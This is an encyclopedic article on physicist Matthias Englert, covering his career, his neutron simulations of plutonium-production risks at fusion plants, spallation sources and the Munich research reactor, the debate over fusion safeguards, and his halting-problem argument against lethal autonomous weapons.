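# Matthias Englert: physicist in arms-control research at IANUS and in nuclear safety at the Öko-Institut

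## Who is Matthias Englert, and how did his career run?

Matthias Englert is a German physicist who works on the spread of nuclear weapons and the safety of nuclear plants. He earned his doctorate at the Technische Universität Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) and later led the physics and disarmament section of its Interdisciplinary Research Group Science, Technology and Security (IANUS). He now works in Darmstadt for the Öko-Institut, an independent German environmental research and consultancy institute, whose page *Dr. Matthias Englert* lists him as a senior researcher for nuclear engineering and facility safety.

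He mostly researches whether civil nuclear technology, from research reactors to future fusion plants, could be used to make weapons. In March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, many news outlets asked him about the risks to nuclear plants, according to the International Nuclear Risk Assessment Group (INRAG, 2022), which he then co-chaired. He has also argued against weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler based this argument on computability theory, the mathematics of what a computer program can and cannot work out.

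### Darmstadt, Stanford, Darmstadt

Englert was at IANUS by 2005, when the German Physical Society (Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft, DPG) listed him there in *Nukleare Nichtverbreitung*, the programme of a session on nuclear non-proliferation at its meeting that year. His talk was about spallation neutron sources, in which an accelerator fires protons at a heavy-metal target to knock out neutrons. Researchers want these neutrons for experiments, but the neutrons can also turn uranium into plutonium. Englert had simulated this plutonium production on a computer, first with very simple targets and then in more realistic scenarios.

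He returned to the subject in one of the three case studies in his doctoral thesis, *Neutronenphysikalische Simulationsrechnungen zur Proliferationsresistenz nuklearer Technologien* (Englert 2010). The other two covered research-reactor fuel and fusion reactors. He passed the oral examination on 13 July 2009, with Franz Fujara and Dieter H. H. Hoffmann as referees, and the university published the thesis in January 2010.

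By then he was at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where he held a postdoctoral science fellowship from 2009 to 2011. He then returned to IANUS as head of a section. He had already done at least part of his doctoral research there, as shown by the 2005 programme and a research report by Liebert, Englert and Pistner (2009), *Kernwaffenrelevante Materialien und Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, which carries his IANUS address and again treats spallation sources. A short biography in CISAC's *Peaceful Fusion* (2013), the announcement of a talk he gave there in April 2013, has him joining IANUS only after the fellowship. Taken literally, that is wrong, but it probably refers to his return.

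CISAC listed Englert's interests as warheads, fissile material, nuclear terrorism and the role of nuclear power in future energy scenarios. It described him as equally interested in the historical, social and political side of nuclear technology, under the label "nuclear philosophy".

Englert probably moved to the Öko-Institut in 2014 or the first weeks of 2015. The overview *Working Group on Physics and Disarmament* for the DPG's 2014 spring meeting still lists him at IANUS, and the society dated that year's printed programme, *Berlin 2014* (2014), to 23 January. The DPG's *Working Group on Physics and Disarmament* (2015) lists him at the Öko-Institut, in a programme that the DPG's *Berlin 2015* (2015) dates to 29 January. He had therefore moved by 29 January 2015, but he may have done so before 23 January 2014, since conference lists can lag behind a change of job.

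The Öko-Institut's project list, *Referenzen*, is consistent with this window but does not narrow it. Englert is listed on none of the power-plant projects finished in 2013 or 2014, but on three finished in 2015. He is also one of seven people listed on an advisory contract for the federal environment ministry that ran from 2013 to 2016, but he may have joined after it began. The exact month of his move remains unclear. The paper on autonomous weapons dates from November 2014, so it came out around the time he changed employers.

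### IANUS

Englert spent the first half of his career at IANUS, a research group in Darmstadt that grew out of the peace movement of the 1980s. Altmann's *Germany*, a short history of disarmament research in German physics, traces the group to a Volkswagen Foundation fellowship programme in 1984 and a few physicists who had been active in that movement. From 1988 the foundation funded IANUS and two other research groups, in Bochum and Hamburg. TU Darmstadt's *History of IANUS* lists four professors as the group's initiators: Kankeleit in physics, Nixdorff in biology, Ipsen in economics and Krabs in mathematics. The university made the project a central institution in the early 1990s. Its members worked on the verification and disposal of nuclear material, models of strategic stability and the detection of biological warfare agents.

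The name IANUS is an acronym and also refers to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, whose temple gate stood open in war and closed in peace. IANUS's magazine *Science, Technology, Peace* (2016) describes the group's field as peace research based on science and engineering.

According to Lederer, Nordmann and Reuter (2018), in *IANUS im FiF und darüber hinaus*, even a technical university expected its scientists to keep values out of their research when the group began, and treating peace as the aim of physics came close to breaking a taboo. The three professors, a political scientist, a philosopher and a computer scientist, concede that peace research can do without such a commitment. A physicist can say only that if you want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, this reactor design is a suitable means. Someone who wanted to make a virus deadlier could use a statement of the same form.

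Their main reason for going further is methodological. Nobody can do good reactor research while ignoring the places where reactors run, because the same nuclear power station may meet the highest safety standards in Germany and be a danger to the world in a country torn by civil war. They credit Englert with having shown this for Ukraine, in work with his Öko-Institut colleague Veronika Ustohalova. The example is a good argument for bringing physicists and political scientists together, but a weaker one for commitment to peace as a value, because a researcher without that commitment could also ask what a civil war does to a reactor.

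The members met for two hours every week to discuss talks, argue about method and turn vague concerns into research questions that might get funding. Two long-standing members, Wolfgang Liebert and Jan C. Schmidt, developed an approach called prospective technology assessment. They wanted scientists to examine designs while these could still change, whereas conventional technology assessment usually comes late and compares finished technical solutions. Lederer and colleagues cite as an example a fusion study in which Englert, a physicist, and Giorgio Franceschini, a political scientist, looked for weak points in plans for reactors that nobody had yet built.

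IANUS won the Göttingen Peace Prize in 2000. According to TU Darmstadt, the physicists Fujara and Liebert largely organised the group's activities around its twentieth anniversary in 2008. Liebert then left for Vienna, and the group changed its programme. In January 2018 it lost its independence and became part of the university's Forum for Interdisciplinary Research (FiF), which encourages research but doesn't conduct any itself.

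The university describes that step as an integration that opens new perspectives. Lederer and colleagues, who wanted to revive the group, write instead that the independent institution no longer exists and that its work continues only on a very small scale. They blame both a research culture that counts only funded projects with publications and the group's failure to renew itself. Funding had long been a problem. When Altmann wrote, IANUS was the only one of the three Volkswagen-funded groups with continuous support from its university or state, but that support was limited and left it dependent on irregular project grants.

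Since Englert left, IANUS has become a network with an annual award and a line of research funding, according to TU Darmstadt's *Topic*. Two professors are now responsible for its content, one in computer science and, since the summer of 2024, one in physics.

### Preventive arms control, proliferation and safeguards

The vocabulary of Englert's nuclear work comes from this group, and the 2009 report sets it out most clearly. Liebert and colleagues start by observing that the main technical hurdle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enough of the right material. They mean above all plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent the isotope uranium-235, but also tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. All of these also have civil uses.

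*Proliferation* is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the material and knowledge to make them, to more states or groups. It can start in a peaceful programme. A country that separates plutonium from spent power-station fuel to reuse it as fuel also acquires material it could use to build a warhead. According to the report, there are about 250 tonnes of plutonium from civil programmes worldwide, roughly as much as in military stocks.

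*Safeguards*, by contrast, are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. For example, an inspector might count the fuel elements in a storage pool and compare the total with the operator's books. Liebert and colleagues call safeguards indispensable but do not believe that they can secure non-proliferation by themselves. In their view, political debate focuses too much on what governments intend and too little on what they are able to do, and once a state has a technical option, it is extremely hard to take it away. They also found that the agency's definition of places that might produce weapons material covered only reactors, so there were no safeguards designed for spallation sources.

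*Proliferation resistance* is the degree to which a nuclear technology's design makes it difficult to use for weapons. A research reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium (below 20 percent) is more resistant than one that runs on highly enriched fuel, because anyone who seized the fresh fuel would have to enrich it further before using it in a bomb.

The wider idea, *preventive arms control*, is to assess a military technology, and limit it where needed, before anyone deploys it. IANUS applied this to civil nuclear technology with a military use. Spallation sources were just reaching the commercial market in 2009, and the report described this as a chance to write inspection rules and change designs before the machines spread. It counted the disposal of existing weapons material as part of the same policy.

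People close to IANUS have themselves questioned how much reactor design can achieve. If a reactor's danger depends on the country around it, design alone cannot remove that danger, and Lederer and colleagues allow that this may lead to doubt about whether nuclear power stations can ever be proliferation-resistant. The 2009 report makes the more modest claim that good design should make proliferation as difficult as possible.

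### FONAS and the Physical Society

By April 2013 Englert also held two offices in the small German community that does this research. According to CISAC, he chaired the board of FONAS, the Research Association Science, Disarmament and International Security, and was vice speaker of the DPG's working group on physics and disarmament.

FONAS brings together the research groups themselves. It grew from informal cooperation between the three groups that the Volkswagen Foundation had funded, which founded it in 1996 at Bad Honnef, near Bonn. In Altmann's time, it held a briefing in the German capital twice a year for members of parliament, ministry staff and journalists. Englert was chairman in the spring of 2013, according to the Stanford biography, but it is unclear when his term began and ended.

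The DPG's group addresses other physicists. The society has some history with the subject, since eighteen leading German nuclear physicists signed a letter in 1957 against nuclear arms for the Federal Republic. It set up the working group in 1998 to run sessions on disarmament at its spring meetings, jointly with FONAS. Speakers cover test bans, missile defence, verification and new weapons technology, and some present government or industry work that would otherwise go unpublished. Altmann estimates that audiences ranged from 20 to 200 people. One of the group's early debates was about highly enriched uranium in the new Munich research reactor, FRM II, whose fuel Englert later studied in his thesis.

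Englert has long served in the DPG's working group on physics and disarmament. He is one of the three people named at the head of its programme in 2013 (*Arbeitsgruppe Physik und Abrüstung*), 2014 and 2015. He is named there again in 2026 (*Working Group on Physics and Disarmament*), with Götz Neuneck of Hamburg and Christopher Fichtlscherer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lists don't give titles, so it is unclear from them whether he has been vice speaker throughout.

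### Collaborators

Englert has published and lectured mostly with people he met in Darmstadt. He worked on preventive arms control with Wolfgang Liebert, a physicist who helped run IANUS. The two also worked with Moritz Kütt on how much uranium is available for nuclear power, the subject of a 2012 talk at the DPG. Liebert later headed the Institute of Safety and Risk Sciences at BOKU University in Vienna.

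Christoph Pistner, also a physicist with a Darmstadt doctorate, worked with Englert on the 2009 report and much of the later work on reactor safety. He moved from IANUS to the Öko-Institut in March 2005, according to the Öko-Institut's *Dr. Christoph Pistner*, nine or ten years before Englert did. INRAG's *Members* now lists Pistner as head of the division in which Englert works.

Englert and the physicists Friederike Frieß and Moritz Kütt examined the proliferation risks of small fast reactors in a joint talk listed in the DPG's *Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). The three then assessed the BN-800, a Russian fast reactor, as a way to dispose of plutonium from weapons, in the session *Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* (2015).

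Giorgio Franceschini contributed the political science to the 2013 fusion study. Veronika Ustohalova worked with Englert on nuclear safety in regions of conflict. Her other projects at the Öko-Institut concern radioactive substances in soil, water and plants. Martin Ziegler wrote the paper on autonomous weapons with Englert and Sandra Siebert. He had previously published on approximate solutions to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

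## What did his research on nuclear proliferation find?

Englert found that future fusion plants and large spallation sources, which need no uranium or plutonium in normal use, could produce enough plutonium to matter for weapons. He also found that Germany's most powerful research reactor could run on low-enriched uranium with modest losses, at least in terms of neutron physics. All three results originated in his doctoral thesis. He developed the fusion and spallation work further with colleagues, and fusion researchers still debate its main conclusion, that such plants need international inspection.

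### How the simulations work

In his thesis, Englert assessed proliferation resistance by calculating how neutrons behave inside a facility. Neutrons keep a reactor running and also turn uranium into plutonium, so the same kind of calculation covers both processes.

He used the Monte Carlo method. A computer program follows a single neutron from its release, using random numbers and measured probabilities to determine how far it flies and whether the next nucleus scatters it, absorbs it or splits. For the fusion model he simulated a million such histories. Their average shows where the neutrons go and how often each reaction happens. A second program then calculates how the material changes as its nuclei absorb neutrons and decay, and the first program runs again with the new composition.

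A reactor's multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The chain reaction continues as long as the operators can hold this factor at 1. Once it drops below 1 with the control rod fully withdrawn, the fuel element is spent. To compare two fuels, Englert therefore had to find out how long each would last and how many neutrons would reach the experiments in that time.

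A calculation like this shows what a given design makes physically possible, but not whether a government would try it or whether anyone would notice.

### Converting the Munich reactor

FRM-II, the research reactor of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), produces neutrons from a single compact fuel element containing uranium enriched to 93 percent. Englert asked whether low-enriched uranium could replace it. At just under 20 percent enrichment, the element would need nearly five times as much total uranium to contain the same amount of uranium-235, and space is limited. He therefore studied monolithic fuel, a solid uranium-molybdenum metal that holds far more uranium in the same volume than the present fuel, which consists of grains dispersed in aluminium.

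He refined a reactor model by the physicist Alexander Glaser, adding the movement of the control rod and a detailed version of the tubes that carry neutrons to the instruments. He also automated the set-up, which let him compare about 200 fuel element shapes.

Englert ended with three fuel options. Fuel at 50 percent enrichment would reduce the peak neutron flux by about 8 percent and would still be usable in weapons, so he saw little gain in it. Monolithic fuel at 30 to 35 percent would work in the existing geometry, and a longer fuel element could lower the enrichment to 20 to 25 percent. Low-enriched fuel was also feasible and would reduce the reactor's performance by roughly 5 to 15 percent. He considered it the best choice for non-proliferation, but it required changes to the fuel element that still needed a safety case, and a fuel that nobody had yet tested and approved for use. He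 thought better instruments could make up for some of the lost performance.

The operator came to a similar view more than a decade later. FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion* dates the first calculations showing that low-enriched operation is theoretically possible to November 2022, and a team working on the conversion published the case in *A Low-Enriched Uranium (LEU) option for the conversion of FRM II* (2023). The design the university is now pursuing differs from Englert's low-enriched versions, which relied on a longer element and thinner cladding. The operator insists on leaving the outer dimensions unchanged and expects to lose at most 10 percent of the flux, averaged over all instruments.

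In late 2026 FRM II still runs on highly enriched uranium. Its 2003 operating licence required conversion by the end of 2010 if a suitable fuel existed, but none did. According to FRM II, test plates of an earlier candidate swelled and burst in 2004, and improved versions also fell short around 2013. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) chose monolithic fuel in 2023. In December 2025 TUM reported in *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* that two plates had withstood irradiation in a Belgian reactor under the conditions expected in Munich. It has since applied for a licence to convert, according to FRM II's *The way to conversion*.

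By November 2026, the French manufacturer Framatome had made the first two fuel plates at their final dimensions, using depleted uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). These plates will never go into the reactor. The next step is a test assembly with low-enriched uranium, with irradiation planned for 2028. MLZ, the neutron research centre in Garching, reported that a lawsuit against the continued use of the present fuel had failed at the final stage of appeal.

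More than 70 research reactors worldwide have switched to lower enrichment, but none is a high-performance reactor like FRM-II. The delay supports Englert's caution about fuel qualification more than it undermines his physics.

### Plutonium from fusion and spallation

A fusion plant would combine deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium, releasing a fast neutron with each reaction. Surrounding layers called blankets would catch these neutrons, collect the heat and make more tritium from lithium. Because this process uses no uranium or plutonium, fusion researchers usually assumed it posed very little or no proliferation risk. Others had warned that so many neutrons could make weapons material, but their estimates were rudimentary or relied on a highly idealised reactor.

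Englert based his estimate for a realistic plant on a tokamak concept published under the European Fusion Development Agreement. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds the hot fuel in place with magnetic fields, and this one would deliver about 1,500 megawatts of electricity. He modelled a 20-degree slice of the ring and treated the inside of each blanket as a uniform mixture, a simplification he thought acceptable for a rough estimate. He had built a first model for an earlier project that the European programme financed, but that study is not public and he could not reproduce its results in the thesis.

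In a later chapter, *Next Generation Nuclear Technologies*, Englert and Harrington describe mature fusion plants as exceptionally capable of making weapons-grade plutonium quickly, and from much less uranium than a fission reactor would need. They add that ITER, the experimental reactor under construction in France, poses no serious proliferation risk because it cannot produce enough neutrons. They still want inspection built into its design because it will set precedents for later plants.

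The third case in the thesis, spallation sources, overlaps with the 2009 report from the same group. Liebert and colleagues counted a source as significant if it could make half a kilogram of plutonium a year. This threshold is cautious, since a source that just met it would need 16 years to make 8 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls 8 kilograms a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

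They then simulated several kinds of misuse, from a converted research source to a purpose-built plant. With one minor exception, every scenario could pass the threshold, and some could produce a few tens of kilograms a year. The product would be almost pure plutonium-239, the isotope best suited to weapons. They considered purpose-built plants the greatest danger, so better design of research sources would address only part of the problem. They also expected potential output to rise as accelerators improved.

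### When would fusion become a military matter?

In *Nuclear Fusion Power for Weapons Purposes* (Nonproliferation Review, 2013), Englert, Giorgio Franceschini and Wolfgang Liebert examined whether any state would use a fusion plant to make plutonium for weapons, a question that physics alone could not settle. They conservatively estimated that one commercial plant could make more than ten times as much weapons-grade plutonium a year as India was then producing. They put India's annual output at no more than 20 to 25 kilograms, which implies over 200 kilograms from the fusion plant.

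For the political side they drew on political science and on experts. In 2010 they emailed a questionnaire to 140 specialists in fusion and proliferation, of whom 22 replied, and in 2011 they held small workshops in Darmstadt. So few replies cannot show what the two fields think. The authors used them for a more modest purpose, to identify what a military role for fusion in the second half of this century would depend on. They named three conditions:

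- *The direction of energy policy.* While fission reactors are common, a state seeking plutonium has a more familiar route. That would change if some countries ran only fusion plants. The authors thought this possible for Italy, Germany and Switzerland, which had given up or were leaving fission but took part in ITER.
- *A peaceful shift of power between rising and declining states.* The authors had the United States, China and India in mind. A government that suddenly wanted a much larger arsenal would value a plant that makes plutonium fast.
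- *Acceptance of the nuclear order.* This means the rules and norms that discourage states from acquiring or expanding nuclear arsenals.

The article is a forecast about an industry that did not exist, and its authors acknowledged that technical and economic obstacles might keep fusion from ever becoming commercial. They cited a European study that expected fusion on the market around 2050. That timetable now looks slow, since Glaser (2025), in *Panel on Nonproliferation and Safeguards Aspects of Fusion*, counted at least 45 companies trying to commercialise fusion, with more than $7 billion in funding.

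They wanted research on safeguards to start as early as possible and run alongside work on the experimental reactors. Franceschini and Englert made the same case to German readers in a report for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), HSFK-Report 7/2013. According to the institute's summary, *Safeguarding Fusion Reactors*, they considered the IAEA's existing rules a good basis but not yet applicable to fusion. They called for legal and technical changes to rule out military use, and the report's German subtitle is a plea for designing fusion to resist proliferation. The members of ITER, who would face the question first, include nuclear powers such as China, Russia and the United States as well as states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea.

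### Safeguards that start with material

Englert and Anne Harrington wrote a chapter about the legal difficulty. Safeguards follow declared nuclear material, on the assumption that a building without any is harmless. That was reasonable when the only large neutron sources were fission reactors, which need nuclear material to run.

A fusion plant or a research spallation source does not need uranium to run. It is not a "reactor" under the IAEA's definition, which requires a fission chain reaction, and it does not customarily use enough nuclear material to count as a "facility" on other grounds. Its operators could therefore gain years of experience with a machine able to make plutonium before the ordinary rules applied to it. Englert and Harrington call this an exploitable gap. They think such plants fall within the agency's mandate, but that routine inspections do not cover them.

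Englert and Harrington also answer two objections. Some experts hold that the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it, already closes the gap because it lets them look for undeclared material. Englert and Harrington reply that inspectors are still looking for material, while the plant itself shortens the time a state would need to make some. Others say the technology is too immature to worry about. Englert and Harrington see its immaturity as the reason to act, because designers can still change it.

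### The dispute over covert production

Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same law. Two of the six authors worked for Helion Energy, an American fusion company. The group agrees that current safeguards do not cover fusion, but regards this as deliberate. In 1968 the United States declared that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons would not affect controlled fusion, and Germany interpreted it the same way. They think the worldwide consensus needed to change the treaty is out of reach.

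They also consider the danger small. They argue that secret production at a known fusion plant is "not a credible threat" because visual checks, environmental samples and detectors at the gates would quickly find uranium where there should be none. They accept that a "breakout", in which a state openly turns its plant to weapons production, is nominally credible. But they think it would be easier to stop than at a fission plant, which already contains plutonium. They recommend export controls instead of safeguards, backed by built-in protections such as remote shutdown.

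The argument about detection is sound but limited, because it depends on who monitors the plant. Hua and colleagues suggest making the detectors a condition of a plant's licence in the United States, which would help against a thief or a dishonest operator. But a government that wanted the plutonium for itself would also control the licensing authority, and international inspection exists for that case. Hua and colleagues also assume that a proliferator would bring in hundreds of tonnes of uranium or thorium, the amount that gives the highest output. Englert and Harrington asked how much would be needed to produce a single significant quantity and arrived at far less.

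A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came down closer to Englert. Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, simulated a compact type of fusion plant that is popular with private developers. They found that it could make a significant quantity in less than six months at full power, with a purity above 99 percent, and called the breakout risk "non-negligible". They describe Englert's earlier fusion models as highly simplified but report that his finding of very pure material agrees with theirs. (They also credit him with a 2010 article that their own reference list correctly gives to Fabian Sievert and Daniel Johnson.)

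Ball and colleagues disagree with Hua and colleagues on two points that matter for policy. Hua's group counts on the Additional Protocol for environmental sampling at fusion plants, but Ball's group writes that the protocol's short-notice access would not apply there under present rules. Hua's group expects that others could disable a fusion plant with little contamination, while Ball's group warns that a military strike on a running plant could release a lot of radioactivity. Ball's group is also more pessimistic about timing. In Iran's case, more than four years passed between the start of the IAEA's formal investigation and the first United Nations resolution finding the country in noncompliance.

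Both groups nevertheless think that monitoring would reveal misuse. Ball and colleagues write that tamper-proof monitoring of the blanket would readily detect it. In *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025) propose detecting antineutrinos, which need not intrude on the plant. Nuclear fission gives off these particles, which pass through almost any wall, and uranium in a fusion blanket would undergo some fission. They calculate that making 8 kilograms of plutonium in a month would leave an easily detectable signal, while slower production would be harder to detect. Glaser, whose reactor model Englert extended in his thesis, recommends involving the IAEA early and designing plants with inspection in mind. Englert and Franceschini made similar recommendations in 2013.

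The size and design of the plant matter a great deal. In *Yinsen* (2026), a study of a small fusion reactor for ships and remote sites, the designers estimate that making a significant quantity would take about 2.2 years of continuous full-power operation, and conclude that standard safeguards would readily detect this. That holds only if the plant is under safeguards, which Englert and his co-authors had asked for.

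Design changes that reduce proliferation risk can also conflict with other controls. Ball and colleagues found that enriching the blanket in lithium-6, the lighter isotope of lithium, slows plutonium production considerably and could give inspectors more time. But lithium-6 is also useful in thermonuclear weapons, and states control its export. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026) raises the possibility that non-proliferation rules will limit how much lithium-6 fusion plants may use. According to the same paper, the level of regulatory oversight fusion plants need is still undecided.

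## What does his paper on autonomous weapons prove, and what does it leave open?

Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler proved that no computer program can determine, for every other program, whether that program could carry out a particular harmful instruction. They concluded that nobody can promise that a weapon will always act morally, and they called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The proof is sound, but it does not show how often a machine would fail or whether human soldiers would do better. The call for a ban depends mainly on further claims about liability and abuse.

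*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* dates from November 2014 and seems never to have appeared in a journal. Englert and his two co-authors probably wrote it for one, since a passage mentions "the audience of this journal". But the bibliographic database dblp lists the paper only as a preprint, and researchers still cited it that way in 2021.

### Four trolley cases

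The three were responding to the claim that military robots could be morally as well as physically superior to human soldiers. Robots feel no rage and take no revenge, and some researchers had suggested programming the laws of war into them.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler tested this idea on four versions of the trolley problem, a well-known thought experiment in which someone at a railway switch has to choose who gets hurt:

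- *The lesser evil.* A runaway trolley is heading for a group of children. You can divert it, but only towards men working on another track. Neither choice is right.
- *The change of heart.* The trolley is heading for an empty track, but a known villainess stands at the switch, ready to send it towards the workers. You can stop her only by shooting her. She is just about to repent, so your shot would injure her for nothing.
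- *The rusty switch.* She does pull the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. You don't know this, and again you would shoot her needlessly.
- *The sabotaged software.* The villainess, who now seems reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch, and she hands over its source code. A robot must detain her while it checks whether any input could make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working. It must eventually release her if the code is safe and keep her in custody if it is malicious.

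A human would do no better than a robot in the first three cases, because there is no right choice or no way to recognise it. In the fourth case there is a right choice, and the code alone determines it. Although the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly, no program can decide correctly for all the software she might deliver.

### The halting problem

The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops when run on a given input. The problem goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. It is *undecidable*, which means that no single algorithm gives the correct answer for every program and input.

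To see why, suppose someone had written a perfect checker, which correctly reports whether any given program would stop on any given input. You could then write a second program, called Contrary, which takes a program's code as its input and runs the checker on that program, with the program's own code as the input. Contrary loops forever if the checker reports that the program would stop, and stops if the checker reports that the program would run forever.

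When Contrary runs on its own code, it loops if the checker predicts that it will stop, and it stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program without loops or backward jumps obviously stops. You can also run a program and wait. If it stops, you have your answer, but if it is still running after a year, you don't know whether it would stop the next day.

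### From halting to sabotage

The switch software always finishes, so the halting problem does not apply to it directly. The three therefore asked whether any input could make a program reach a particular instruction, such as the one that sends the trolley towards the workers. Their Proposition 10 states that this question is also undecidable, even for programs that finish within *c* × *n* + *c* steps on every input of *n* bits, where *c* is a fixed number.

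They proved this by turning every halting question into a question about sabotage. Take any program B and any input *y* for it. Then write switch software that does the following:

1. It reads an incoming signal and counts its bits, *n*.
2. It simulates the first *n* steps of B running on *y*.
3. If B has stopped by then, it sends the trolley towards the workers.
4. Otherwise it sets the switch safely.

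This software always finishes quickly, because it never simulates more than *n* steps. It can do harm only if B eventually stops, in which case a long enough signal will trigger the harmful instruction. A robot that could always detect the sabotage could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Suppose B stops at step 1,000. All of the roughly 10<sup>301</sup> signals of up to 999 bits then look harmless, but any signal of 1,000 bits or more sends the trolley into the workers. Only the length matters in this example, so a tester who knew the design could try one signal of each length and find the sabotage on the thousandth attempt.

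If B never stops, the software is safe and passes every test. But even after a billion tests, the robot cannot rule out that a slightly longer signal would cause harm. Such testing eventually finds any sabotage, but it can never prove that safe software is safe.

A cleverer robot could clear some honest programs, for instance by detecting an obvious endless loop in B. But it could not clear all honest programs without also clearing some sabotaged ones. If it could, running it alongside the search would always give the right answer, which Proposition 10 rules out.

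The three also gave a military version, in which terrorists manipulate the software of self-driving cars so that whole convoys crash. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their code. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious, and no program can always decide this correctly.

This scenario is far-fetched, since a weapon choosing a target would seldom have the target's source code. Its mistakes would more often come from missing information, as in the case of the rusty switch. Proposition 10 applies more naturally to the weapon's own software. In one of the paper's examples, a defence ministry buys a networked weapon with many components from a single foreign company and wants to check all of its embedded code for sabotage. No automatic check can do that reliably for every possible program.

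### How the press and readers reacted

The paper soon received online coverage, some of it inaccurate. The technology site Motherboard misspelled Englert's name and called him "the ethicist", although he is a physicist. It described the computer as controlling the switch and choosing between five lives and one, whereas the robot in the paper inspects someone else's software. But it correctly noted that the halting problem does not stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe.

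KentuckyFC, a user of the discussion site Slashdot, gave a more accurate summary under a misleading headline, *Halting Problem Proves That Lethal Robots Cannot Correctly Decide To Kill Humans*. The theorem shows only that no program is right in every case, not that a robot can never decide correctly. KentuckyFC also pointed out that if the human brain works like a computer, people cannot solve the problem either. The three had deliberately left that question aside.

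### Does finite memory rescue the robot?

Mike James objected on the programming site i-Programmer in November 2014 that real machines have finite memory, which makes their halting problem decidable. Such a machine has a limited number of states. If it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state, and without new input it will loop forever.

James is right that the theorem does not strictly apply to a computer with a fixed amount of memory, but this is little help in practice. A commenter on KentuckyFC's post gave the example of a tiny machine with 16,384 states, which a computer could check in an instant. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so 2<sup>8,192</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>2,466</sup>. A computer checking a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> of them.

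These numbers rule out testing every state individually, but not more efficient methods, since a single proof can cover a vast number of states. For example, a program that adds two numbers can be proved correct without testing every pair.

In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021), the computer scientists van Leeuwen and Wiedermann obtained a more general result that does not depend on unlimited memory. They called the 2014 case "somewhat special" and asked whether an observer can tell from a robot's program and behaviour that it will always follow given rules. They considered any rule, legal, ethical or otherwise, that a robot can either keep or break.

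Their first theorem uses the halting problem. They describe a robot that simulates another program, a hundred steps at a time. The robot behaves well while the simulation runs, but may start breaking the rules if the simulated program stops. No algorithm can always determine whether such a robot will stay harmless. The simulation may need more and more memory, so James's objection applies here too.

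The second theorem avoids this objection because it does not use the halting problem. Suppose a small, fast module could always predict whether a robot's next action towards another robot would be ethical. A robot could then carry a copy of the module and run it on its own situation. If the module predicted that the robot would send an ethical instruction, the robot would send an unethical one, and vice versa, so the module must be wrong about this robot.

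This result rules out only modules that a robot could run itself and that must always answer yes or no. If robots have limited memory, it does not cover a testing laboratory that has far more computing power than any robot or that may answer "don't know". Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest limiting the kinds of program that robots may use.

### Rare cases, human soldiers and refusing code

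Englert, Siebert and Ziegler concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial. Their theorem shows only that the robot fails on some programs. An army would most want to know whether an algorithm could handle "most" programs, but they leave that question open. They say it is difficult because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion depends on how one encodes them.

Englert and his co-authors also make no claim about human performance. Several Slashdot readers objected that a robot only needs to do better than a frightened, exhausted 18-year-old soldier. This objection is strong, because the theorem rules out only a robot that is always right, not one that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

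The robot could also avoid the problem by refusing any software that comes without a proof of safety. Such a proof may be impossible to find, but checking one is a routine task that always ends. If "safe" is defined correctly, the robot would never approve sabotaged code, though it would also reject some honest code. In the paper this counts as a moral failure because the robot would keep an innocent engineer in custody, but a real railway could release her and keep using the old switch.

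One Slashdot reader similarly proposed treating code as malicious when it is too convoluted to verify. That rule is reasonable for a switch but terrible for the drones, which would then kill the passengers of honest convoys. A drone would instead have to hold fire until it had proved the code malicious, and some attacks would succeed while it was still searching for a proof.

A later argument has a similar weakness. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, imagines a drone that has learned its moral principles from data and is already on course to strike an airbase when civilians appear. No machine can determine in every case whether the drone will finish reconsidering, so the drone might strike because it never reached a new decision. But engineers could program it to abort if it has not decided within, say, two seconds. Passamonti concludes that such machines cannot be moral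 agents, but whether they are safe enough to use is a separate question.

### From the theorem to a ban

Imperfection alone does not justify a ban. Another Slashdot reader remarked that if it did, computers would also have to be banned from hospitals, aircraft and traffic control. Others replied that humans supervise those systems and can switch them off, which might not be possible with a fully autonomous weapon.

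The call for a ban therefore needs further premises, the first of which concerns liability. A court can punish a soldier who breaks the laws of war, but if an autonomous weapon breaks them, it is unclear whether the manufacturer or the owner is responsible, and nobody knows how to punish a machine. If an unmarked drone crosses a border, its victims may not know who sent it or whether this was an error or an attack.

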